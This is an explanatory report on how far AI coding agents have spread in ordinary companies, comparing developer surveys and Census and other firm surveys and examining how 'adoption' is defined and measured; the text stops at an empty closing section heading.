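# AI coding agents in ordinary companies: how far they have spread, what they have changed, and forecasts of their value for 2025-2026

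## What coding agents are and what "adoption" can mean

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps. A person describes the task in plain language, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the Copilot agents sold by GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many companies keep their code. People disagree about how far agents have spread outside the technology industry and what they have changed there, partly because they mean different things by "adoption". It can mean that a company has bought licences or that its developers have mostly stopped typing code, and within a single firm the figures for these two measures can differ tenfold.

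### Completion, chat, agents

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI coding tools into three generations. The first is code completion. As the developer types, the tool suggests how the line or function might continue, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. These tools draw mostly on the code near the cursor. GitHub released the best-known example, Copilot, in October 2021.

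Chat came next, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers could describe a problem in words and get back a whole function, which many pasted from the browser into their editor. Specialised editors such as Cursor and Windsurf soon put the chat next to the code. The developer still had to put the code in the right place, run it and check whether it worked.

Agents take over much of that remaining work. They plan, act, check and revise in a loop until they meet a stopping condition. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as shifting from driver to reviewer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates this generation of tools from 2025, which matters when reading older research. Borg and colleagues, for example, note that the results of their late 2024 experiment largely predate agents.

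The newer tools have not replaced the older ones. Copilot now includes completion, chat, automated code review, and agents that run in the editor, on the command line, and on GitHub's servers. Cursor began as an editor with chat and grew into an agent environment. So someone who says "I use Copilot" may accept a few suggested lines a day or hand over whole tasks, and a survey that counts agents as "assistants" will mix the two kinds of use.

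### One task, from instruction to merge

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The program sends the model a prompt containing the instruction, a list of available tools and some facts about the working folder. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the prompt grows each time and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the program eventually replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost that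 way.

Suppose a wholesaler of building supplies employs 50 developers to maintain its ordering, stock and invoicing software. Some invoices are a penny short on sales tax because the software rounds the tax on each line. For three lines at £1.12, taxed at 20%, it charges 22p per line, or 66p in all, but 20% of the £3.36 total rounds to 67p. A large customer's accounting system rejects the invoices.

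A developer opens the agent in the folder with the invoicing code, tells it that tax should be rounded once, on the total, and asks it to find the cause of the error, fix it and add a test. The agent searches for the tax calculation and reads that file and the files that depend on it. It runs the existing tests, which are small programs that check the code against known right answers. They all pass because none covers this case. The agent writes one that does, which fails, then changes the rounding and runs all the tests again. The new test passes, but an old one fails because credit notes use the same function. The agent reads the credit-note code, adjusts it and reruns the tests. Depending on the settings, the developer either approves every edit and command or lets most of them through while separate software blocks the risky ones.

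So far this work exists only in the developer's copy of the code. To get it into the shared code, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual stages: making a separate branch of the code, saving changes to it, opening the request, discussing and revising the changes, and merging them. Reviewers comment on particular lines, automated checks run, and the merge goes ahead once the required approvals have been given and the required checks have passed. At the wholesaler, the reviewer remembers that some of the Irish subsidiary's customers want tax rounded by line. The agent could handle either case in minutes, but finding out whether those customers still want this takes an email to the finance department and a day's wait. Then someone merges the change, and it goes out with the next release.

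The developer could also have assigned the bug report to an agent on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, that agent works in a temporary environment, runs the tests and can open the pull request. A session can last at most 59 minutes, and each task is limited to one pull request in one repository (a project's store of code). Where a repository requires approvals, the person who requested the work can't provide one that counts, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so a second person has to spend time reviewing each pull request.

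In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers using coding agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. All 13 kept some control over the implementation, and the nine who were working in their own field carefully reviewed every change the agents made. The survey respondents were recruited through AI projects on GitHub, so they were probably keener on AI than most developers. They still reported modifying the agent's code about half the time. Models have improved considerably since then, and developers may check less now.

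### The ladder of adoption

Back at the wholesaler, a manager wants to know the adoption rate for coding agents. Here are some answers, all invented and all true of the same 50 people in the same month:

| Rung | Developers | "Adoption rate" |
|---|---|---|
| The company bought them a licence | 50 | 100% |
| They have tried an agent at least once | 36 | 72% |
| They use one every week | 22 | 44% |
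| They use one every day | 12 | 24% |
| They delegate most of their code to one | 4 | 8% |
| The company has changed its process around agents | does not apply | no |

The vendor's report of 100% adoption and a sceptic's report that almost nobody works that way can both be true. The bottom row has no headcount because it describes whether the company has rearranged planning, review, testing and releases to suit the new way of producing code. The wholesaler has not, and still waits for an email from finance. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that has. AI tools came to write most of its code, and automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

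Many dashboards measure the upper rows of the table. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) notes that Microsoft counts an employee as an active Copilot user after one intentional action in 28 days. Microsoft also publishes a stricter "habitual" category, for use in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. GitHub defines "agent adoption" as the percentage of active, licensed Copilot users who tried an agent in the current calendar month, which excludes developers who didn't use Copilot at all. If 40 of the wholesaler's 50 developers used Copilot this month and 24 of them tried an agent, adoption is 60% by GitHub's definition but 48% of all developers. If ten of the developers who only use completion then stopped using Copilot, GitHub's figure would rise to 80% even though no one else had tried an agent. The same dashboard's usage charts also leave out the command-line version of Copilot, which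 is an agent.

In May 2026, GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026) announced a finer measure, with phases running from "code first" through "agent first" to "multi-agent" and a threshold of two active days in 28. This is better than a single count, but the phase depends on which products a person uses and hardly at all on how much they use them. GitHub also counts automatic assignment of its AI reviewer as use of an agent product. A developer could apparently reach "agent first" because their employer switched on automated review, without ever giving an agent a task.

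Researchers with access to raw logs can define adoption more sensibly. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of Microsoft's own engineers, separates first use from retention, which it defines as activity on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their editor were more likely than others to try the command-line agent, but less likely to keep using it.

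Intensity of use is harder to measure than frequency. Young, a consultant who proposes his own measure, cites workplace-monitoring data in which 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools. Those data cover workers in general, and time spent in a tool is a poor measure for coding agents because an agent can work for half an hour while its user is in a meeting. The share of merged code that agents wrote would be a better measure if companies labelled it reliably.

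Adoption figures also depend on who gets counted. A survey of firms counts the wholesaler as a single "yes" whether four of its developers use AI or all 50 do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, while another survey in the same note, as TechInformed reported, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that changing the wording of a survey question raised the reported American rate. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* reported that 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool in January 2026, while 18% used Claude Code.

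### Ordinary companies

Here, an "ordinary company" means a firm or public body that does not develop frontier AI and is not one of the large technology companies or start-ups in the main tech centres. Examples include banks, hospitals, town councils, machine makers and wholesalers. There are several reasons to expect agents to fare differently in these organisations than at an AI laboratory.

One is the age of the code. He and colleagues found that output rose mostly in newer repositories and barely in legacy ones. A firm whose invoicing system dates from 1998 has mostly legacy code, so it may gain little. They studied a software company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on spending, so they advise reading their results as an upper bound.

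Adoption can also mean that a company has bought a tool. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that before a large organisation adopts a coding tool, its legal, security and procurement teams vet the vendor, verify that it will protect the company's code and customer data, and negotiate terms. A scheduled contract review already brings those teams together. At other times, a manager has to write a separate business case, wait in the legal and security queues and find the budget. When a company adopts an agent may therefore depend more on its contract calendar than on what its developers think of the tool.

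Confidentiality and regulation can rule out a product even after its release. In interviews for *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), people at larger companies said data policies forbid public language models and limit them to internal tools. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) cites earlier work on safety-critical embedded software, where engineers need deterministic behaviour and a traceable record. File access controls also matter to security teams, such as those at banks. GitHub lets administrators hide sensitive files from Copilot, but its cloud agent ignores those exclusions and can read and change the files.

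The last difference is that a software company can sell an extra feature, while the wholesaler sells cement and its software is a cost of doing so. The wholesaler has few developers and probably nobody whose job is to try out new tools. That may slow adoption, but a ten-person firm with no procurement department can subscribe in an afternoon, and a small team with years of postponed requests may get more from an agent than a well-staffed one. Ordinary companies vary widely, so their results probably will too.

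### Typical or unusual, and three separate questions

People disagree about whether online accounts of coding agents describe typical practice or an unrepresentative minority. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a viral essay in which an AI company's chief executive described developers stating what they want and walking away while the model builds it. One critic called the essay "weaponized hype". The suspicion that online talk misrepresents the profession is older than agents. In 2012 Hanselman argued in *Dark Matter Developers* that most programmers, 99% by his guess, never blog, post or go to conferences. His examples included a municipal office on an outdated web framework and a bottling plant in Mexico running Visual Basic 6. A third possibility is that the enthusiasts are early and everyone else will work the same way in two years. Finding out whether they are early or just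 unusual requires measuring adoption repeatedly over time.

People on both sides also confuse three questions: how many developers use agents, how much more they produce, and how much money results. In the invoicing example, one developer used an agent. The fix took perhaps an hour instead of a day, which is a speed gain, and the team may have merged one more pull request that week. That same fix was worth a great deal if the customer had been holding back large payments, but almost nothing if the error turned up once a year. The employer cares about the value gain, meaning the extra useful work a person delivers, which counts of users or pull requests don't measure directly.

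Murphy-Hill and colleagues measure output by merged pull requests, but caution that a merged request is not the same as the value it delivers. At the company He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per developer nearly doubled, and so did the number each reviewer had to handle. The count of merged requests per developer doesn't include that added review work.

Vendors' dashboards are less rigorous. GitHub's includes an "adoption multiplier", which divides the average number of pull requests merged by engaged Copilot users by the average for passive ones. Suppose the wholesaler's 12 busiest developers were merging 20 a month before they had any AI, everyone else was merging 10, and the busy ones were the first to take up agents. The dashboard would show a multiplier of 2 even if the agents had no effect. This is called a selection effect, and He and colleagues found one at their company,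 where early adopters had been merging nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted the tools.

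## Surveys of developers: how many use coding agents at work

Surveys can cover developers at any employer and every tool they use, while GitHub's dashboard covers only people with a Copilot licence. But survey results vary widely. JetBrains, which sells code editors and coding agents, found that 90% of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly in the summer of 2026. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had put the figure at 50% of its respondents that April. The gap probably comes partly from what people count as an agent and partly from who answered.

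### JetBrains: nine in ten every week

In JetBrains' January 2026 AI Pulse survey of more than 10,000 professional developers, 90% regularly used some AI tool at work. That figure includes people who only asked a chatbot questions. According to JetBrains, 74% used a tool built for developers, such as a coding assistant, an AI code editor or an agent.

More than 15,000 professional developers answered JetBrains' main annual survey between May and July. The company's *AI Coding Agents* reports that 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, counting both local and cloud agents. Since January, the share of developers using Claude Code had risen from 18% to 39% and the share using Codex from 3% to 16%, while the share using Cursor had fallen from 18% to 12%. The share using Copilot was 21%, down from 29% a year earlier. Most people who used Claude Code used it more than any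 other AI coding tool.

More developers used agents weekly in the summer than had used any specialised tool in January, which is odd because agents are only one kind of specialised tool. Use may have grown that fast, since Claude Code's share doubled. But the shares JetBrains gives for seven leading products add up to only 110%, and many developers use two or three of them, so the seven together probably reach fewer than 90% of developers. Several also offer plain completion or chat, so some of their users may not use agents. Either less common tools make up the difference, or some respondents define "agent" broadly.

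JetBrains recruits respondents more carefully than most surveyors do. It found most of its January respondents through Instagram ads, used Zhihu in China, and drew about 16% from its own research panel. The ads didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics, and mostly left out the company's name. Both 2026 surveys were available in eight languages and had regional quotas proportional to the estimated number of developers in each region.

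JetBrains then reweights the answers. If a region has 20% of the world's developers but supplies 10% of the responses, each response from there counts double. The summer survey's weights cover region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. Familiarity matters because the company's customers are more likely to respond, and JetBrains conceded in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) that some of this bias might remain after weighting.

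None of the weights corrects for interest in AI. Suppose half the developers in every region use agents weekly, and those who do are twice as likely to finish the questionnaire. The survey would report 67%, and weighting by region wouldn't change that. But for the survey to report 90% when the true share was 50%, users would have to be nine times as likely to respond as non-users, which seems implausible because the survey's ads didn't mention AI. The daily figure of 68% is less reliable, because a true share of 50% could produce it if daily users were only about twice as likely to respond.

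### Stack Overflow: a series with breaks

About 49,000 people answered Stack Overflow's annual survey in 2025. It defined agents as "autonomous software entities that can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention", so a developer who approved every command an agent ran could fairly have said they didn't use agents. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 14% of respondents used agents at work daily, 9% weekly and 8% less often, while 38% neither used them nor planned to. By comparison, 47% used some kind of AI tool daily.

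Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports on a smaller "pulse" survey of about 1,100 people in late April 2026. Of these, 37% used agents daily, 13% weekly and 9% less often. The basic question was the same as in 2025, so comparing the two surveys gives the best evidence of growth in Stack Overflow's data, although the 1,100 volunteers may differ from the 49,000 people who responded in 2025.

The pulse survey's chart seems to have swapped the labels for two groups. It shows the share of people avoiding AI altogether rising from 14% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. In the original 2025 results, however, 14% is the share who used AI only for completion, and 38% is the share with no plans to use agents.

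The main 2026 survey, Stack Overflow's Developer Survey, opened on 23 June, ran for seven weeks and drew 30,903 responses. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a software training firm, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

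Stack Overflow (2026) states on its results page that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but Ardan Labs describes the same data as covering only people who use AI daily. Of these, 26% used it for one to two hours a day, 24% for two to four hours, and 31% for four hours or more. If AI users in general are as likely to be daily users as people with coding assistants or agents are, then roughly 60% of all respondents used AI daily, about half used it for at least an hour a day, and just under a fifth used it for four hours or more.

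People mostly used AI on code they already knew. According to Stack Overflow, 67% used it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% used it for debugging. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. According to Ardan Labs, 58% used it to write or improve tests, and half used it to understand an unfamiliar codebase.

Joining these results into one line can mislead, because the trend depends on which 2025 figure is used. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share using AI tools as 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Adding the 83% for 2026 would suggest that growth has nearly stopped. Starting from the 2025 headline figure of 84% would show a slight fall, because that figure included people who only planned to use AI.

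Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains how Stack Overflow's survey changed. Until 2025 it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and gave respondents a list of tool types to tick. The list may raise the figure by reminding people of tools they would otherwise forget, while the reference to work may lower it by excluding students and hobbyists. The definition of a professional developer changed too. The 2026 survey no longer asked whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead counts people who create code as a primary part of their job.

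The respondents also choose themselves. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so its most engaged users are the most likely to see the survey and respond, as Waters (2026) pointed out. This could bias the results in either direction. The survey may miss some of the heaviest AI users, because developers who now take their questions to an agent have less reason to visit the site. It may also miss people who have never paid attention to online programming communities, and they may use AI less than average.

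The questionnaire's length, 103 questions, adds to the problem. Only about 14,400 people answered the question on attitudes to AI, fewer than half of those who responded to the survey. In 2025, about two-thirds answered the equivalent question. The people who skipped it may have had little interest in AI, or may have lost patience with the survey before reaching it.

Between the two annual surveys, in October 2025, Sonar ran a smaller one of more than 1,100 developers. The company sells software that checks code for faults. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that 72% of those who had tried AI coding tools used them every day. That is much higher than Stack Overflow's 47% for the same year, but Sonar's figure leaves out developers who had never tried the tools, and Sonar recruited partly from its own user community.

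| Survey | When | What it counted | Among whom | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 2025 | Autonomous agents at work | All who answered the question | 14% |
| Sonar | October 2025 | AI coding tools | Developers who had tried them | 72% |
| Stack Overflow pulse | April 2026 | Agents at work | All respondents | 37% |
| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | Coding agents at work, local or cloud | Professional developers | 68% |
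| Stack Overflow | June–August 2026 | Coding assistants or agents | People who use them | 73% |

Only the comparison between Stack Overflow's two questions about agents shows growth in this table, from 14% to 37%. The last column alone would suggest that daily use jumped, halved and doubled again within about a year.

The gap between JetBrains and Stack Overflow is harder to explain. The pulse survey included executives, students and researchers, but counting only full-stack developers (those who work on both the visible part of an application and the systems behind it) raises weekly use only from 50% to 51%. A few months of growth and a looser definition of "agent" could account for some of the difference between that and 90%. They can't account for all of it, because the share of people using agents every week in the JetBrains survey was higher than the share using any AI tool at all in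 a Stack Overflow survey that overlapped in time. The two companies evidently reached different people. A cautious reading is that by mid-2026 a clear majority of the developers who answer surveys used agents at least weekly, and between two-fifths and two-thirds used them daily.

### Did trust really rise from 31% to 87%?

Stack Overflow's 2026 results page announces that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". If true, that would be a remarkable change of mind. These were the answers:

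| How far respondents trusted AI output in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% excludes only respondents who didn't trust AI for most tasks, were unsure, or didn't use it. In 2025 Stack Overflow had instead asked how much people trusted the *accuracy* of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". 33% chose one of the two trusting answers, 46% one of the two distrusting ones, and the rest took neither side.

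A developer who checks everything an agent writes because she expects mistakes might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 she would naturally answer that she trusts the output when she can easily verify it, which puts her among the 87% even though her opinion hasn't changed. Counting only the people who trusted AI for "many tasks" gives 23% for 2026, which would mean trust fell by ten points. That comparison is no better than Stack Overflow's, because the 2025 question asked how much people trust AI and the 2026 question asks when they trust it.

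Even the starting figure of 31% is doubtful. The 2025 results give 33% for all respondents, and 31% only for developers with more than ten years' experience. The figure may also have been confused with the share who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, which Tech Brew (2025) reported as 31%.

The question on whether people view AI tools favourably is a better guide to the change in mood, because Stack Overflow altered it only slightly. Favourable answers fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose to 62% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of all respondents who were very favourable grew from 23% to 32%, while unfavourable answers rose slightly, from 20% to 22%.

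The surveys agree that few developers trust AI unconditionally. Sonar found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Stack Overflow found that 3% highly trusted AI's accuracy in 2025, and 7% trusted it for important decisions in 2026. Sonar has a commercial reason to stress distrust, and most developers would probably hesitate to say they fully trusted a colleague's code. Sonar's more useful finding is that only 48% always checked AI-assisted code before saving it to the project.

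People supervised their agents in other ways. In the April pulse survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% required approval before agents changed a system. More than two-thirds used only one agent at a time. Worries had eased a little since 2025. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%.

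These surveys cover developers' habits and opinions. Stack Overflow, JetBrains and Sonar did not inspect respondents' code, so the results can't show whether the half who trust AI merge more bugs than the half who are wary of it. For output, the surveys have only respondents' own estimates of how much more they get done.

### Banks, factories and small firms

The April pulse survey has the most direct evidence on ordinary companies, because Stack Overflow broke down daily use of agents by industry. Daily use was 44% in software development, 38% in manufacturing, 36% in healthcare, 35% in government, 31% in retail, 31% in banking and 17% in energy. Most of the other industries trailed software development by only six to thirteen points.

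The groups are small, however. If the 1,100 respondents had divided evenly among the 13 industries listed, each would have had about 85 people, and chance alone could shift a figure by ten points in either direction. The six-point difference between software development and manufacturing could easily be due to chance. Oddly, computer systems design, at 28%, came below government. The question covered agents for any kind of work, so some who said yes may not have used them for code.

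Daily use was 55% at financial technology (fintech) firms and 31% in banking and financial services, a gap that is probably too wide for chance. People in both industries handle money and sensitive data, but banks tend to have older systems and more layers of approval. That may explain the gap, though the survey didn't test it. In the 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company's IT or security teams had strict rules that kept them from using agents. In the 2026 pulse survey, 63% of full-stack developers disagreed that such policies were a barrier. The published answers are grouped differently, so they don't show whether the rules have loosened.

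Company size seems to affect which tool developers use as well as whether they use one. In January 2026, JetBrains found that 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, compared with 29% of developers overall. Large companies may already buy other software from Microsoft, which would make adding Copilot easier than vetting a new supplier. The tools' relative popularity also depends on the survey. In JetBrains' summer figures, Copilot's share was about half of Claude Code's, but among agent users in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 59% used Copilot and 66% used Claude Code.

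DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief about JetBrains' annual report from November 2026, states that more than half of agent users relied on AI for over 60% of their development tasks in the previous month. It also states that organisational adoption was markedly higher in small companies than in large ones. If the brief is accurate, procurement slows adoption in large companies more than a lack of specialists does in small ones.

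In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, about half of those who gave their employer's size worked in organisations with fewer than 500 people, not counting those who worked alone. The overview of the results reports employer size and AI use separately, but Stack Overflow also publishes the individual answers, so researchers can compare AI use at small and large employers. They would need to treat people who work alone as a separate group, because these people have no security department to forbid AI tools and usually no colleague to review their code. Their share of respondents rose from 4% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

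Countries differ mostly in which products developers use. In summer 2026, 47% of developers in the United States used Claude Code, compared with 39% worldwide. In India 15% used Google's Antigravity, compared with 6% worldwide, and in China Cursor's share dropped from 28% to 16% in about half a year. Stack Overflow's data are weaker for comparing countries. The company acknowledged in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) that its survey software blocks several countries, including Iran and Cuba, and that some people in China might have trouble opening it.

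These surveys may entirely miss the developers who matter most for this question. Someone who looks after a town council's old database, has no Instagram account and rarely visits Stack Overflow has little chance of seeing any of the questionnaires. Weighting can only count another developer from her region more heavily, and that developer may be more interested in new tools. If people like her make up a fifth of the profession and only 30% of them use agents weekly, a survey that finds 90% weekly use among everyone else overstates the true figure by 12 points. Nobody knows how large that group is. A survey that samples from a list of organisations, instead of relying on volunteers, might at least reach her employer.

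## Surveys of firms: how many businesses use AI and what changed for them

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. It draws the sample from a register of almost every private employer in the country, including those that surveys of developers can miss because their programmers never visit Stack Overflow. In autumn 2026, about a quarter said yes. But the question covers any kind of AI, so a café that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer whose developers use agents to write most of their code. Surveys of firms mostly measure AI use in general, and only a few of their questions are about coding.

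### How the Census Bureau counts

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how the survey, known as BTOS, works. Each year the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of roughly 200,000. Most questions cover the previous two weeks. A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, and each panel gets it once every 12 weeks. Consecutive surveys therefore cover different firms, and small changes between them can be due to chance. The share of firms using AI dropped from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026 and was back at 18.9% a month later.

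The survey is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census working paper, puts the response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, with about 117,000 businesses responding. The bureau gives extra weight to answers from the states, industries and size groups where few firms replied. The top size group is "20 or more employees", so the adjustment treats a firm with 25 employees the same as one with 25,000.

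As in the developer surveys, no weighting corrects for the chance that people interested in AI are more likely to respond. This probably matters less here, because nearly all of the 24 questions in BTOS are about sales, staff, prices and deliveries, and few owners would fill it in just for the two about AI.

The survey leaves out farms, railways, businesses without employees and all of public administration, including town councils.

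### A quarter of all businesses, two-fifths of the large ones

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that republishes Census Bureau figures, shows the national rate of AI use by businesses rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The bureau then reworded its question, and the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

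Size makes a large difference, but only above about 50 employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October, one full rotation of the sample:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The true figures for early October were probably about a percentage point higher, because averages lag when a rate is rising. The smallest firms have recently moved slightly ahead of those with five to 19 employees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with at least 20 employees, and fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI.

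Large companies are also more likely to report using AI because a firm of 3,000 counts as an adopter even if only one person in marketing uses a chatbot.

In the same Census article, 39.7% of firms in the information sector reported using AI in spring 2026, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. The information sector's share may be below half because the sector includes cinemas and local newspapers as well as software publishers, and excludes firms that write software under contract, which count as professional services.

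### Three wordings of one question

Until November 2025 BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". This was a poor way to find coding tools in ordinary companies, whose software is nearly all internal. If a cement wholesaler's developers used an agent on its invoicing software, its manager could honestly have answered no, because the firm's business is selling cement. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", so the same manager would now have to answer yes.

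The national rate had risen gradually from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), and the new question raised it to about 18%. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found the largest relative jump in manufacturing, where the rate rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services. Manufacturers evidently used AI more in the office than on the production line. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, leaving a gap between the two series.

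A chart that joins the old and new series shows a boom in the winter of 2025 that was mostly due to the change of wording. The old series had also given the misleading impression that companies were losing interest in AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at large companies fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the new wording, Willison's averages for companies of the same size rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

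The bureau introduced the third wording on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order on "Super Intelligence". It now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", and adds that this was formerly called AI. The change in examples may matter more. The old ones were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The new ones include "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding", so the question that every firm gets now mentions coding. That could prompt a few more firms to say yes, while the new name could put some off. The rate barely moved, so either both effects are small or they cancel out.

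### The few questions about coding

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (BTOS) included a supplement with more detailed questions on AI. In the questionnaire (2025), the Bureau asked firms what their employees had used generative AI for in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 13% of the firms using generative AI selected "software coding or debugging", compared with 85% for writing and editing.

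Bonney and colleagues estimate that 23% of all firms have staff who use AI. Multiplying this by the previous figure suggests that roughly 3% of American employers had anyone using generative AI to write or fix code that winter. The share may be lower, since the 23% covers every kind of AI. In the supplement's questions about business functions, 41% of adopters, or about 7% of all firms, reported using AI in information technology. IT includes much besides programming, such as helping staff who have forgotten their passwords.

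Neither question distinguishes between using a coding agent and getting ten lines of script from a chatbot. The answers are also nearly a year old, and the share of developers using Claude Code doubled in the first half of 2026.

In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, one in five small and medium-sized businesses said they use generative AI coding tools, a far higher share than the Census estimate (BizTech, *1 in 5 SMBs Use Generative AI Coding Tools*, 2025). The article opens with a café owner and a skincare brand, and few businesses like those employ programmers. Some owners may have counted asking ChatGPT to repair a web page. The Census estimate is a safer measure of how many firms use AI to program, because it starts from a list of all employers.

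The consultancy McKinsey asked about coding agents directly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that about two in ten organisations were "scaling" them, as were 31% of larger enterprises. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its survey respondents are probably more involved with AI than the average manager. Even so, most of their organisations were not yet scaling coding agents by the summer of 2026.

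British official statistics don't fill the gap. The Office for National Statistics found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, and that the average adopter used 1.6 technologies (The Next Web, *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*, 2026). *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the same survey down by firm size for 2025 and reports rates of 24% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 44% among those with 250 or more. These rates are higher than the American ones, perhaps because a list of technologies helps respondents remember what they use.

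The UK government's 2025 *AI Adoption Research* sorts AI by type of technology. Text generation and language processing form one category, used by 85% of adopters, which may include both an estate agent's property descriptions and a software company's code. Only 7% of adopters used agentic AI of any kind. That is about 1% of all businesses, because 80% neither used AI nor planned to, and another 5% only planned to.

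*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a working paper for the association of chambers of commerce, found that AI use and labour productivity tended to go together in the rest of Europe between 2021 and 2025. The links were clearest for image recognition, process automation, and marketing and sales, none of which is software development.

### How nearly all developers and few firms can both be right

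JetBrains found that 90% of developers used agents every week in the summer of 2026, when about 22% of American firms used AI of any kind. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of developers and the second is a share of firms.

Imagine an economy of 100 firms with 1,000 employees. Ninety-two of the firms are restaurants, builders, dentists and the like, with 600 employees and no programmers. The other eight are larger. They employ 400 people, of whom 50 are developers, and every one of the 50 uses a coding agent. Nobody else uses AI. The adoption rate for coding agents is then:

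| Counting | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Developers who use an agent | 100% |
| Employees of firms where someone uses an agent | 40% |
| Firms where someone uses an agent | 8% |
| Employees who use an agent | 5% |

The firm rate can't rise above 8% however good the agents become, unless firms without programmers start writing software.

Suppose that only three of the eight firms use agents, but that these three employ 45 of the 50 developers. Then 90% of developers use agents and only 3% of all firms do, which matches JetBrains' figure and the Census estimate. The numbers of firms and developers are invented, so the match doesn't show which survey is right. But the example shows that both can be right, so the BTOS estimate doesn't refute a survey of developers.

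Developer surveys can also obscure how many firms have no agents. In the example, five of the eight firms that write software have none, but they employ only one developer each and hardly affect the total. Those five could easily be the ordinary companies this report covers.

### Jobs and working methods

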